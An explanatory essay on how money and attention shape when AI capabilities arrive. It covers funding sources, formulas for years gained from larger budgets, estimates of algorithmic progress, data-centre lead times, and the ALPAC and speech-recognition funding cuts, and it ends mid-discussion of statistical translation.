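# How funding and public attention affect when AI capabilities arrive

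## What does it mean for an AI capability to be feasible before it is funded?

An AI capability is a task that an AI system can do at a stated level of quality, such as transcribing speech with few errors or translating a news article well enough for a reader to follow it. Its arrival date is when somebody first builds a system that can do the task. People who study technology disagree about what determines that date. Some think capabilities arrive soon after computers become powerful enough, so funders can shift the date slightly at most. Others think funders and researchers largely choose which problems get solved, and that a capability can be feasible for years while money and public attention go to other problems.

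Testing either view on a particular capability requires a feasibility date as well as an arrival date. The feasibility date is the earliest date at which a well-resourced team could have built the system if it had tried. Capabilities usually arrive later than that, for reasons such as nobody having thought of the idea, the right people being busy, or the work itself taking time. The funding gap is the part of the delay caused by lack of money. Arrival dates are mostly a matter of record, but estimating a feasibility date means judging something that did not happen. That judgement depends on what goes into an AI system and how quickly anyone can obtain it.

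### What goes into a model, and what money can buy

Nearly all current AI systems rest on deep learning, the method of training large neural networks from examples instead of writing rules for the task. A neural network is a long series of simple calculations arranged in layers, and its behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. During training, a program feeds the network an example, compares the output with the desired one, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. The program repeats this an enormous number of times.

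The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides AI development into stages. Developers first collect and clean text, images or other data. In pre-training, which takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, the network learns general patterns from the data. Post-training then adapts the model to particular uses, partly by rewarding good answers. Human graders pick out these answers or, in mathematics and programming, software checks them. Finally, developers connect the model to other software, such as a web search or a filter for harmful requests, and release it.

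On this account, three inputs drive progress. Compute, the amount of calculation measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), has grown about fivefold a year for the largest models. Training datasets have grown about two and a half times a year. Better methods have cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of somewhere between two and six each year, and the range is wide because this is hard to measure. Two further inputs are even harder to count. Progress requires people who can do the work, and there are few of them. Developers also need a way to measure success so they can tell whether a change to the model helped.

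A rich buyer can get some of this within weeks. Cloud companies rent out chips that already exist. For people and data, Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey of the field, gives two examples from 2025. Google hired the key staff of Windsurf, a start-up whose software writes code, and agreed to pay $2.4 billion in licence fees as well. Investors valued Mercor, which finds subject experts to help train other companies' models, at $10 billion. But Google's deal did not increase the number of engineers in the world. Likewise, when one laboratory outbids another for chips, its own project speeds up but the field has no more compute than before. So money can bring one capability forward at the expense of another far more easily than it can bring everything forward.

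Adding computing capacity takes years. OpenAI signed a $300 billion contract for capacity with the cloud company Oracle in September 2025, and the contract begins in 2027. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Meta has committed to pay a fifth of the $41 billion cost of data centres in Louisiana and Texas, and will start leasing those in Texas in 2028 and those in Louisiana in 2029. Microsoft had the money but lowered its planned spending for 2026 by $5 billion, to $170 billion, because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity.

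Training new researchers is slow too, and higher investment does not by itself attract them. Private investment in American AI companies rose by 160% in 2025. Yet the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has dropped by 89% since 2017, and by 80% in the last year alone, according to Stanford HAI. (The country still has more of them than any other, so the drop need not mean that projects went short of staff.)

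Some inputs may not be for sale at any price. A funder cannot buy recordings that nobody made, or shorten the time it takes to collect twenty years of patients' medical histories. Many tasks also lack good measures of success. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap", in which systems do well on tests and worse in real use, and paying for more tests does not guarantee one that captures what users want. Finally, someone has to think of a new method. Paying more researchers presumably makes that more likely, but how much more likely is unknown.

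### Three senses of "feasible"

Someone who calls a capability "feasible in 2005" may mean that the machines of 2005 could physically have done it if somebody had gathered enough of them, that some funder at the time could have afforded it, or that somebody at the time had good reason to think it worth trying. The dates when a capability first meets each of these conditions can be decades apart.

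A hypothetical program reads handwritten parish registers and gets 99 words in 100 right. Suppose that training it in 2000 would have cost $6.4 billion and taken every large computer its builders could rent, and that the price of compute halves every two years. The training run is physically possible in 2000, but no archive would reasonably pay for it. Suppose also that no existing funder could put more than $100 million into such a project. After six halvings, the cost falls to that limit in 2012, but nobody tries because nobody has reason to believe that the method would work on old handwriting. In 2018, a group working on bank cheques publishes a result that makes the method look promising. A team spends a year raising money for the run, which now costs about $9 million, then works for two years and finishes the program in 2021.

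So the same capability was feasible in 2000, 2012 or 2018, depending on the definition. The definition given earlier, what a well-resourced team could have done had it chosen to try, gives 2012 and therefore a delay of nine years. Two of those years went on the work itself, which a team starting in 2012 would also have needed. One year went on looking for money and is part of the funding gap. The other six are harder to classify. If a small exploratory grant in 2012 would have produced the crucial result by 2014, four of the six were also due to lack of money, and the funding gap is five years. If the result depended on a lucky idea that no grant would have brought sooner, the gap is one year.

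The example also assumes that a team in 2012 would have used the method that worked in 2021. This matters because methods improve, so the date a capability became feasible depends on which method is assumed. At the low end of the range that Bengio and colleagues give, better methods halve the required compute each year, which reduces it by a factor of about a thousand over ten years. Estimates based on today's best method therefore give a very early date. Computers of that date could have run the method, but a team of the time could have used it only if they could also have discovered it.

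Sometimes a capability needs almost nothing except the right method. Language models used to be bad at adding large numbers, but their performance jumped once users instructed them to work step by step. Researchers might have expected slow improvement as the models grew. The machines and the money were already in place, and users only had to add an instruction that took almost no effort to type.

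Virtual reality, an example from outside AI, may have become feasible only after many failed attempts had drained much of the interest in it. Gwern's essay *Timing Technology* recounts that people foresaw it in the 1950s, half a century before computers or screens were remotely good enough. Palmer Luckey, whose company Oculus finally made a popular headset, says somebody could have built one in 2007 for a few thousand dollars, or in 2008 for about $500, but "nobody was paying attention". Luckey is not a neutral source, because this account reflects well on him. If it is roughly right, though, lack of money was not the obstacle, since a keen hobbyist could afford a few thousand dollars.

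### Who pays for AI

Whether a project is affordable depends on who might pay, and the possible payers differ in size by a factor of several hundred.

Public agencies paid for much of the early research. Stanford HAI counted $5.05 billion in US federal grants for AI-related work in 2024, plus about $0.8 billion in contracts and other agreements. Roughly 40% of the grant money came from the National Science Foundation and another 40% from the health department, so much of it presumably went to medical uses of AI. The National Science and Technology Council's *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement* (2026) puts the 2026 budget request for AI research and development alone at $2.8 billion, and describes such research as a deliberate complement to what industry pays for. European governments committed about $3.7 billion in AI contracts from 2013 to 2024, excluding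 grants. China's government works partly through state-run investment funds, which put an estimated $184 billion into AI firms between 2000 and 2023.

Venture capital firms invested $258.7 billion in AI companies in 2025, or 61% of all venture capital worldwide, according to the OECD's *AI firms capture 61 percent of global venture capital in 2025* (2026). Of that, $109.3 billion went to firms that provide computing infrastructure and hosting. AlgeriaTech's news article *The Numbers That Should Worry Everyone* gives a less reliable figure for the first quarter of 2026 of about $297 billion in worldwide venture funding, 80% of it for AI. If it is right, AI companies received nearly as much in those three months as in all of 2025.

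Large technology companies spend more than anyone else. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and SpaceX plan capital expenditure of as much as $828 billion in 2026, mostly on data centres and chips, according to *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). At that rate, they spend the equivalent of the American government's annual request for AI research about every thirty hours. This comparison somewhat overstates the gap, because some of the building serves ordinary cloud business. *Hyperscaler capex > $600 bn in 2026 a 36% increase over 2025* (IEEE ComSoc, 2025), a forecast from the end of 2025, puts the AI share at about three quarters. It also implies spending of roughly $440 billion in 2025 for a slightly different five, with Oracle in place of SpaceX. These companies long funded capital investment from revenue, but in the third quarter of 2026 four of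 the five spent more on it than their operations brought in, and they increasingly borrow.

Adding the venture capital and the capital expenditure together would count some spending twice. A start-up that raises a billion dollars may spend much of it renting chips from a cloud company, and the cloud company's purchase of those chips is included in the capital expenditure total. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* estimates that the five largest cloud companies owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

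Philanthropy is the smallest source of funding, and it now mostly funds AI safety or public uses of AI rather than new capabilities. Coefficient Giving, the largest donor listed in the *AI safety funder bulletin*, gave $400 million to AI safety work in 2025 and expects to give $1 billion in 2026. The McGovern Foundation made more than $75 million in AI grants in 2025, according to Devex's *McGovern Foundation’s AI grants prioritize institutions over breakthroughs* (2025). Ten foundations have together promised $500 million over five years, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Foundations Commit $500 Million to Curb AI Developers’ Influence* (2025).

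In early 2026 Bengio and colleagues put the compute for one frontier training run at about $500 million, and projections for the next generation ran from $1 billion to $10 billion. The whole American request for AI research would pay for five or six runs at the lower price. The $400 million that Coefficient Giving put into AI safety in 2025 would not have paid for one. *How Philanthropy Built, Lost, and Could Reclaim the A.I. Race* (The Chronicle of Philanthropy, 2025) describes how donors helped build AI as a nonprofit research field before costs outgrew them. *Who Could Fund Future Artificial Intelligence Development?* (Parker, Miller and Levaunt, 2025) sets out the unresolved dispute over whether governments will have to step in as costs rise further or companies can carry on alone. So far the companies have managed. Nearly any of these funders could pay for smaller capabilities, like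 the parish registers, if they took an interest.

### The history nobody observes

These figures describe what funders did. Identifying a funding gap also requires a claim about what would have happened if they had paid sooner, which nobody can observe. This counterfactual problem applies to every claim that money did or did not delay an AI capability.

Hindsight also distorts estimates of when a capability became feasible. Gwern points out that Google, whose success now looks inevitable, took about four years to find a profitable business model, and that its founders had tried to sell the company to several rivals before then. People remember the winners and forget the many similar attempts that failed, so the winners' success looks obvious afterwards. In AI, this tends to make people date feasibility too early, because once a method works, it is hard to recall how unpromising it seemed.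 Tallies of past delays are biased in the other direction, because capabilities that are feasible today but unfunded appear on no list of inventions, and their delays are left out.

Researchers have only indirect evidence about whether a capability could have arrived earlier with more funding. A funding cut can serve as a natural experiment. If one branch of AI lost its money and similar branches did not, a slowdown in that branch alone suggests that money mattered, unless funders made the cut because the work had already stalled. Rebuilding an old system with modern knowledge but only the machines and data of its day can show that the capability was physically possible then, but it hardly shows that anyone could have known how to build it. Comparing fields or countries can show whether better-funded problems were solved sooner, although funders tend to back problems that already look close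 to a solution. Researchers can also use trends in the price of compute and the quality of methods to model how many years a larger budget would have saved, assuming that those trends would have been the same under different spending.

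## How much sooner does a capability arrive when more is spent on it?

If a capability gets cheaper to build every year, a funder with more money can afford it earlier, and a short formula gives the number of years. Suppose that building it costs K today and that the cost falls at a steady rate g, so that after t years it is K·e^(−gt). A funder with budget B can pay once the cost has come down to B, at t = ln(K/B)/g. A funder with m times as much money can pay once it has come down to mB. The gap between the two dates is

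years gained = ln(m) / g

Here g is the natural logarithm of the factor by which the cost falls each year. If the cost falls fourfold a year, g is ln(4), or 1.39, and a tenfold budget brings the capability forward by ln(10)/1.39, or about 1.7 years. If the cost falls only 1.4-fold a year, g is 0.34 and a tenfold budget brings it forward by about 6.8 years. The parish registers example is close to this slower case, because the price there halves every two years, which is a 1.41-fold fall each year. A funder willing to spend $1 billion instead of $100 million could have paid for that training run in 2005 instead of 2012.

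The starting cost K cancels out, so only the ratio of the budgets matters. Going from $1 million to $10 million saves as much time as going from $1 billion to $10 billion. Extra money saves the most time when the cost is falling slowly, because waiting then does little to lower it.

Money can also buy higher quality at a given date, but with sharply diminishing returns. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, gives predictions for models that write computer programs. Raising the computing budget from $10 million to $100 million lifted the share of programs that passed their tests from about 65% to about 75%. A billion dollars would buy about 80%, and a trillion about 90%. Nobody was going to spend a trillion dollars on this, but if costs fall fourfold a year, $100 million does the work of a trillion after about six and a half years. (Record pass rates had in fact already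 overtaken these predictions, because users had found cleverer ways to apply existing models.)

### How fast the cost falls

The cost of a training run is the compute it needs divided by the compute that a dollar buys. Better hardware increases the compute that a dollar buys, and better methods reduce the compute needed. The yearly improvement factors multiply, so g, the rate at which the cost falls, is the sum of the two growth rates.

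Hardware progress is easier to measure. Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar* divides the combined performance of the AI chips sold in each quarter by the money spent on them. This ratio has grown by 49% a year since 2023 in constant dollars, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) cites about the same rate over six decades, roughly 1.5-fold a year. But the gains have been uneven. Performance per dollar rose only about 6% a year until mid-2024, then began doubling yearly as Nvidia's Blackwell chips took over the market.

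Estimates of algorithmic progress vary far more. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combined results from 38 tests into a single capability score for 179 models. It then measured how much the score rises with compute alone, using three families of Meta's LLaMA models, because models within a family share a training recipe and differ in size. It attributed the rest of the improvement in leading models to better methods. By this method, the compute needed for a given score falls about sixfold a year, but results for individual families ranged from no fall to a fiftyfold fall.

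Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, measured capability by the length of task that models can complete instead of by a test score, and got about 3.5-fold. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed about fourfold in 2025, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. At the low end, Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* finds about 1.6-fold with model size and training data held fixed. At the high end, MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) finds 16-fold to 60-fold by tracking the models that reached each level with the least compute so far. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews most of this evidence and settles on tenfold, with an 80% interval of twofold to fiftyfold.

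Combined with hardware that improves by 49% a year, these estimates give the following gains:

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Yearly fall in cost | Gain from doubling the budget | Gain from a tenfold budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (hardware only) | 1.5-fold | 1.7 years | 5.8 years |
| 1.6-fold (Gundlach) | 2.4-fold | 10 months | 2.7 years |
| 3.5-fold (Whitfill and colleagues) | 5.2-fold | 5 months | 1.4 years |
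| 6-fold (Ho and colleagues) | 8.9-fold | 4 months | 1.1 years |
| 10-fold (Epoch AI) | 15-fold | 3 months | 10 months |
| 60-fold (MIRI, upper figure) | 89-fold | 2 months | 6 months |

The faster rates probably overstate the benefit of waiting for someone who wants to build a capability for the first time. Part of the measured progress comes from distillation, in which developers train a small model on the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's performance for about 3% of the training compute. Copying a capability this way takes much less compute, but somebody has to build the larger model first. Sparse data also produces implausible estimates. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with a fifth of the training compute. Epoch AI notes that, taken literally, this implies a yearly improvement of 5^12, or more than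 200 million-fold.

Some capabilities are affordable to train but too expensive to use. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of reaching a given score on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering falls five- to tenfold a year. At that rate, a user willing to pay ten times as much per answer can reach the same score 12 to 17 months sooner.

### When better methods also depend on spending

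So far the formula treats better methods as something that turns up whether or not anyone pays for research. Economists usually assume otherwise. Whitfill and colleagues, who want to forecast how slower growth in compute would delay AI, use a law that Charles Jones proposed in 1995 for research in general:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) · E^λ

A measures the quality of methods, so when A doubles, a given result needs half as much compute. The left-hand side, dA/dt, is the speed at which A rises. E is the research input, which Whitfill and colleagues take to be the compute researchers use for experiments.

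The exponent λ measures how much progress speeds up when more research happens at once. At λ = 1, doubling E doubles the speed. Economists usually allow for a lower value, because parallel teams partly repeat each other's work. At λ = 0.5, doubling E raises the speed by only 41%.

The exponent β says how quickly ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by A gives the proportional growth rate of methods:

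g_A ∝ E^λ / A^β

When β is above zero, each further 1% improvement in methods takes more research than the last. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives examples of easy gains that the field has used up, such as removing duplicated text from training data.

Suppose now that research compute grows at a steady rate g_E. Then E^λ grows at the rate λ·g_E, and A^β grows at β·g_A. Methods can improve at a constant rate only if these are equal, which gives the steady state:

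g_A = (λ/β) · g_E

If methods improve faster than this, A^β outgrows E^λ and progress slows down; the reverse happens if they improve more slowly. If research compute stopped growing, methods would keep improving, but by a smaller percentage each year. On this view, the fast rates in the table last only as long as research effort keeps multiplying.

The law also shows what would have happened if the whole field had spent more. Let research compute at date t be E₀·e^(g_E·t), and suppose that it had been m times higher at every date. Because m = e^(ln m), the richer field would have had

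m · E₀ · e^(g_E·t) = E₀ · e^(g_E·(t + ln(m)/g_E))

which is the amount that the poorer field reaches ln(m)/g_E years later. So the richer field has the same history, moved earlier by ln(m)/g_E years. Methods depend on past research compute, so they move by the same amount. Capabilities do too, provided that training compute is also m times higher. The exponents λ and β have no effect on the size of the shift, which depends only on how fast research compute was growing.

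*From AGI to ASI* puts yearly growth at 1.5-fold from hardware, 2.5-fold from investment and threefold from methods. On these figures, a project with ten times its rivals' budget and the same methods would be ahead by ln(10)/ln(1.5 × 2.5 × 3), or a little under a year. The lead would be longer if the rivals' budgets weren't growing. If the whole field had ten times as much money, the gain would be ln(10)/ln(1.5 × 2.5), or about 1.7 years, because the methods would also come sooner.

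A tenfold increase in spending brings capabilities forward by more years when compute is growing slowly. If budgets are flat and research compute grows 1.4-fold a year only because chips get cheaper, spending ten times as much makes capabilities arrive 6.8 years sooner. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic's spending on compute, by contrast, is growing fourfold a year, from $433 million in 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. At that rate, if chips also improve by half each year, a further tenfold increase in spending would bring capabilities forward by about 1.3 years.

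However, a sudden increase in spending takes time to have its full effect. A field whose budget jumps tenfold still has its old methods and must first do the research it missed. Whitfill and colleagues say that at present growth rates the field gets halfway to catching up in a matter of months. The time needed is roughly ln(2)/(λ·g_E) years, so it would be about four years if λ were 0.5 and research compute grew only 1.4-fold a year. A short burst of funding in a slow period could easily end before the field had caught up.

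### What research input achieves, and whether it means people or chips

The data do not determine λ and β separately, but their ratio is easier to estimate because in the steady state it equals the growth rate of methods divided by the growth rate of research input. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) take both rates to be about threefold a year, which makes the ratio 1. Whitfill and colleagues cite 0.95 for OpenAI. The closest equivalent in Tadepalli is 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52.

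The central estimates are closer together than the evidence warrants. Cunningham and colleagues rely on the estimate that methods improve threefold a year. If the rate is nearer tenfold, as Epoch AI says, and research input grew as Cunningham and colleagues assume, the ratio is 2.1. Most of this work also addresses a different question, whether AI systems that do AI research could keep accelerating with no extra compute. The threshold for that is a ratio of roughly 1.

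For funders, the ratio matters when extra money goes into research but not into larger training runs. At the growth rates in the example above, a tenfold increase in spending on both brings capabilities forward by 1.7 years. With a ratio of 1, a tenfold increase in research spending alone brings them forward by half as much, about ten months. Tadepalli's interval gives a range of six to fifteen months.

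Research takes people as well as chips. In an appendix, Whitfill and colleagues replace E, the compute for experiments, with E^(1−α)·L^α, where L is the number of researchers, and cite a value of 0.67 for α at OpenAI. At that value, doubling the number of researchers raises research input by 59%, and doubling the compute for experiments raises it by 26%. Under this formula, a laboratory can make up for a shortage of chips by hiring more people, without limit, which may be quite wrong.

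In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Whitfill and Wu tried to measure how well researchers and compute can substitute for each other, and got opposite results from two models. In their baseline model, the two are strong substitutes. Their other model accounts for the larger experiments needed each year to test ideas on leading AI models. In that model, researchers and compute hardly substitute at all, so adding researchers without adding chips contributes almost nothing. Whitfill and Wu later joined Cunningham and colleagues in calling these findings inconclusive.

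Experiments seem to matter a great deal to AI progress, judging by how laboratories use their chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went into final training runs. Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has described many ideas that work in small models and fail in large ones. A laboratory could find out how much progress depends on staff and how much on compute by giving its teams random amounts of both and comparing the results, but that would be expensive. It is unclear whether a grant that pays only for salaries would speed up frontier work by much.

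### Methods that only pay off at scale

A lack of compute may also hold back methods if the best ones help only those who train large models. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested this by removing improvements from a modern language model one at a time and measuring how much more compute it then needed to reach the same error. Most improvements cut the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Together they cut it by a factor of 7.9 compared with an LSTM, an older type of network, which is less than the 21.7 predicted by multiplying the separate savings. Even with generous allowances for untested improvements, the total saving for small models was less than a factor of 100. An earlier study had estimated a factor of 22,000 from 2012 to 2023.

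The team then trained networks of different sizes and found two changes that could explain most of the gap. The first is the Transformer, the design that replaced the LSTM from 2017. Its advantage grows with compute. It needed about an eighth of the LSTM's compute to reach an easy target and about a twenty-ninth to reach a harder one. Extending the trend to the compute of 2023 gives a 352-fold saving. The second is training smaller models on more data for the same compute, which saved another 3.7-fold and also matters more at large scale. Measured in logarithms, the two changes account for 88% of the total 3,360-fold gain. That total is about 2.1-fold a year for the largest models.

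Gundlach and colleagues experimented on models with at most 29 million weights, then extrapolated the LSTM results to training runs more than 100,000 times larger. They did not test improvements in data, which Epoch AI thinks explain much of recent progress. But their finding that the Transformer's advantage grows with scale comes directly from the experiments rather than from the extrapolation.

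If this finding holds up, the first formula needs a different g for small and large projects. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that over a decade, methods for small training runs improved only about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold they allow for Moore's law (the steady improvement of chips). At those rates, a tenfold larger budget brings a capability forward by about three and a half years for a small project, compared with about two years for one at the frontier. Small funders therefore gain less by waiting than the headline rates of algorithmic progress suggest. In an extreme case they gain nothing, because a method that saves more at larger scales keeps adding to measured progress as the largest models grow, even if nobody invents anything new.

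Compute can also determine whether anyone discovers a method at all. An idea that looks mediocre in a small test may be the best one available in a large model, but a poorly funded group can't run the larger test. Epoch AI's *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI* notes that better methods have contributed about as much as better hardware in chess programs and in software for some logic and optimisation problems. This match is easier to explain if better methods depend partly on hardware than if they come from insight alone. Faster chips could let researchers try more ideas, or make practical those that were too slow before, although Epoch AI calls this conclusion speculative.

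Another explanation, suggested by Cunningham and colleagues, is that researchers found methods suited to large models because they expected to have large models. If compute had stayed scarce for decades, they would have had good reason to look for methods that get more out of small training runs, as university groups do today. In that case, a field with less funding would have developed different methods, and perhaps reached some capabilities in a different order, which the simple shift in dates does not capture.

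### Turning money into chips

All of these calculations ignore the time it takes to turn money into compute, which runs to years in the Oracle and Meta deals. Epoch AI estimates the delay at each level of investment:

| What the buyer has to do | Investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
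| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Build a very large data centre or a power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrade a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Build a leading-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Each tenfold increase in compute adds a delay of roughly a year. Some builders have been much faster than usual. Elon Musk's xAI finished its Colossus data centre, with over 100,000 chips, in 122 days, a project that normally takes one to two years. Epoch AI accepts that the added delay could be as short as four months, but its more recent *Trends in AI* still estimates that a gigawatt data centre, the largest kind now in use, takes about two years to build.

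Lead times can cancel much of the time a bigger budget saves. If methods improve 3.5-fold a year, a tenfold budget brings a capability forward by 1.4 years, but an extra year of construction reduces that to about five months. If methods improve tenfold a year, the budget saves only ten months, which is less than the extra construction takes, so the funder would do better to wait for the cost to fall. These delays apply to a funder who starts from nothing. A funder who ordered construction years ahead keeps the full gain, but has to commit the money before knowing whether the capability is worth having.

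Investors rarely commit very large sums before seeing what smaller investments earn. When Sam Altman of OpenAI tried to raise $7 trillion for chips and data centres in early 2024, investors and chip makers reacted with disbelief. Epoch AI expects investors to scale up in steps of about tenfold, checking what each step earns before paying for the next. Longer construction times therefore delay investment too, because the results of each step take longer to come in. If OpenAI's stock of compute kept growing 2.2-fold a year, the company would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030. With the longer lead times, Epoch AI estimates that it would have one in about 2035.

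The fastest way for a laboratory to put more compute into one capability is often to reassign chips it is already using for other work. A laboratory that uses a tenth of its research compute for final training runs could, in principle, make one run several times larger within weeks by stopping experiments. Epoch AI expects leading laboratories to keep enlarging their training runs in this way for a year or two, even if their total compute grows more slowly.

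## Did the funding cuts of the 1960s and 1970s delay machine translation, speech recognition and neural networks?

The formulas so far describe budgets that hold steady or grow, but in the 1960s and 1970s several branches of AI lost most of their funding, in periods known as AI winters. American agencies largely stopped funding research on machine translation after 1966 and on speech recognition by the mid-1970s. Support for neural networks dwindled in the second half of the 1960s. All three now work well, but that alone doesn't show that the cuts delayed them by decades.

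But funders may have cut these fields because the work had already stalled. One way to check is to look at people who kept working on the same problem with other money. If they made no progress for years, money was probably not the main obstacle, but if they did well, those who lost their grants might have too.

### What ALPAC stopped

By 1964 the Department of Defense, the National Science Foundation and the CIA had funded machine translation research, mainly from Russian into English, for about ten years. They appointed the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), with John Pierce of Bell Labs, the American telephone company's research laboratory, as chairman. The committee published its report in November 1966, and Hutchins (1996) reviews its contents in *ALPAC*.

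The committee first asked whether the government needed machine translation. It found no shortage of translators. One government service had 4,000 under contract and used about 300 of them in an average month. Scientists who needed to read a lot of Russian could learn it well enough in 200 hours or less. Assuming that people take twice as long to read raw machine output as a good human translation, the committee calculated that human translation was cheaper for any document with more than 20 readers. The Air Force's machine translation service, which had people correct the output, took 109 days to deliver a document, while outside contractors took at least 65. The committee saw "no immediate or predictable prospect of useful machine translation".

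Some of this criticism was unfair. The committee considered only the American government's need for translations from Russian. It also compared the raw output of four systems, two of them unfinished prototypes, with a dozen sentences from a 1954 demonstration. The demonstration's builders had designed it to handle only a restricted set of sentences, so the comparison made it seem that ten years of research had made translation worse. Still, Hutchins agrees that the quality was poor and did not appear to justify the spending.

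The sums were small by later standards. The committee put the total at $20 million over ten years, but Hutchins thinks American translation research received closer to $12–13 million, because the larger figure includes conferences, other linguistics and a lot of computer equipment. So the cut removed a little over a million dollars a year.

Sources differ on how long funding stopped. Hutchins says about twenty years. The linguist Mark Liberman, in *These can be aptly compared with the challenges, problems, and insights* (2008), writes that people credit ALPAC with ending nearly all government support for more than two decades, although the Air Force kept paying to develop Systran, a system for translating Russian. In lectures he gives a shorter gap, saying that no American research funding went to translation or speech recognition from 1975 to 1986. The estimates differ partly because the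 field shrank gradually. A project at Wayne State University lasted until 1972 and one at the University of Texas until 1975. Others had ended before the committee reported. Those at Washington and Michigan stopped in 1962, and Georgetown University, whose system the committee singled out for criticism, had received no funding since 1963.

Japan's experience suggests what the United States may have missed by cutting funding for machine translation. By 1989 Japanese companies were selling about ten translation systems. At a conference in Oiso that April, users said these systems cut the cost of translating between Japanese and English by 30–40%. However, a speaker from Fujitsu said that only a tenth of the 300 or so sites with its system used it. An American attendee thought the raw output was probably not much better than what ALPAC had rejected, though Japanese is harder to translate into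 English than Russian is. The head of a large Japanese laboratory told him that progress would come from new technology rather than from extending the existing systems.

How long the cut delayed progress therefore depends on the capability. If somebody had kept improving the systems of 1966, Americans might have started using them years earlier for rough drafts that save a patient editor some time. But the Japanese experience suggests that more money for the same methods would have done little to produce translations that people could read without an editor. Those methods relied on dictionaries and grammatical rules that experts wrote by hand.

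### Pierce's letter and the speech researchers who carried on

In 1969 Pierce turned to speech recognition in *Whither Speech Recognition?*, a letter to an acoustics journal. He argued that a typewriter able to take dictation on any subject would need a native speaker's intelligence and knowledge of English. He also thought the research was badly done. In his account, people built elaborate programs on untested hunches, the programs failed for obscure reasons, and nobody gained clear knowledge. He called the work "an experience, not an experiment", and thought money kept coming because the subject was glamorous.

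Public funding continued for a few years after the letter. ARPA, the Defense Department's agency for advanced research (later renamed DARPA), paid for a speech programme in the first half of the 1970s and then let it lapse. But companies continued to work on speech, above all IBM, which started a speech group under Frederick Jelinek in 1972.

Jelinek's group treated recognition as a problem in statistics. Given a recording A, the program looks for the sequence of words W with the highest value of

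P(W) × P(A | W)

P(W) is the probability that somebody would say those words. The group estimated it by counting how often short runs of words occur in a large body of text. P(A | W) is the probability that a person saying those words would produce that sound, which the group estimated from transcribed recordings. The program contains no grammar and no facts about the subject. It ranks "their house" above "there house" because the first is far more common in print. Pierce was right that the earlier research was undisciplined, but useful dictation turned out to need much less understanding than a native speaker has.

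The companies made real progress without public grants. According to one industry consultant, a system with a 20,000-word vocabulary could handle continuous speech from any speaker in 1987, though a researcher at Bell Labs thought the consultant's picture of the technology too optimistic. Public funding had returned only in 1986, so it can have contributed little to such a system.

### Charles Wayne and the common tests

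The money returned because Charles Wayne, a programme manager at DARPA, found a way to answer Pierce's complaints. In 1986 he began to fund research in which every group worked on the same task with the same data. NIST, the government's standards institute, then tested all the programs as a neutral body.

Before this, a group could test its program on its own recordings. A low error rate might then mean a good program or an easy test, and nobody outside could tell which. With shared recordings, the usual measure became the word error rate:

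(words wrong + words missed + words added) / words actually spoken

If a speaker says 100 words and the program gets six wrong, misses three and adds one, the word error rate is 10%. Anyone can compare that figure with another group's result or with last year's, so DARPA could see what its funding was producing.

Many researchers disliked the arrangement, and some compared it to first grade, where teachers tell children exactly what to do and test them over and over. But automatic scoring let researchers try a small change, keep it if the error fell, and try another. People who had objected to two tests a year began testing themselves every hour. Some groups took part without funding.

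Liberman, whose lectures are the main source for this story, says that no other kind of programme could have won American funding at the time. He has a stake in this account because he founded the Linguistic Data Consortium, which distributes much of the shared data. If he is right, the funding winter helped produce the method that later made progress so steady. Public funding of the tests also mattered. A company has little reason to collect expensive recordings and give them to its rivals, so IBM's spending was a poor substitute for public money here.

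The earlier formula for a whole field gives a rough estimate of the delay. Suppose that public grants would have doubled the research effort on speech between 1975 and 1986, and that the effort otherwise grew about 40% a year as computers became cheaper. Speech recognition would then have been ln(2)/ln(1.4), or about two years, ahead of where it was. If grants had tripled the effort, it would have been a little over three years ahead. Both figures are slightly too high, because a field needs several years to make full use of a bigger budget.

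A fair estimate is therefore that lack of money delayed good dictation by two or three years, with a wide margin of error because the multiplier is a guess. Missing ideas probably added little delay after the early 1970s, when IBM already had the statistical approach, although nobody organised common tests until 1986. Most of the remaining delay came from slow computers and a shortage of recorded speech.

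### Could statistical translation have come sooner?

In the late 1980s members of IBM's speech group applied the same formula to translation. To translate a French sentence F, their program looked for the English sentence E with the highest value of P(E) × P(F | E). The first factor favoured sentences that sound like English, and the second favoured sentences that could plausibly be translated as F. The group estimated the second factor from the proceedings of the Canadian parliament, which are published in both languages.

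Warren Weaver, a mathematician at the Rockefeller Foundation, had suggested the basic idea in 1949, that a computer might treat a foreign text as English in code. A team also needed parallel text and a fast enough machine.

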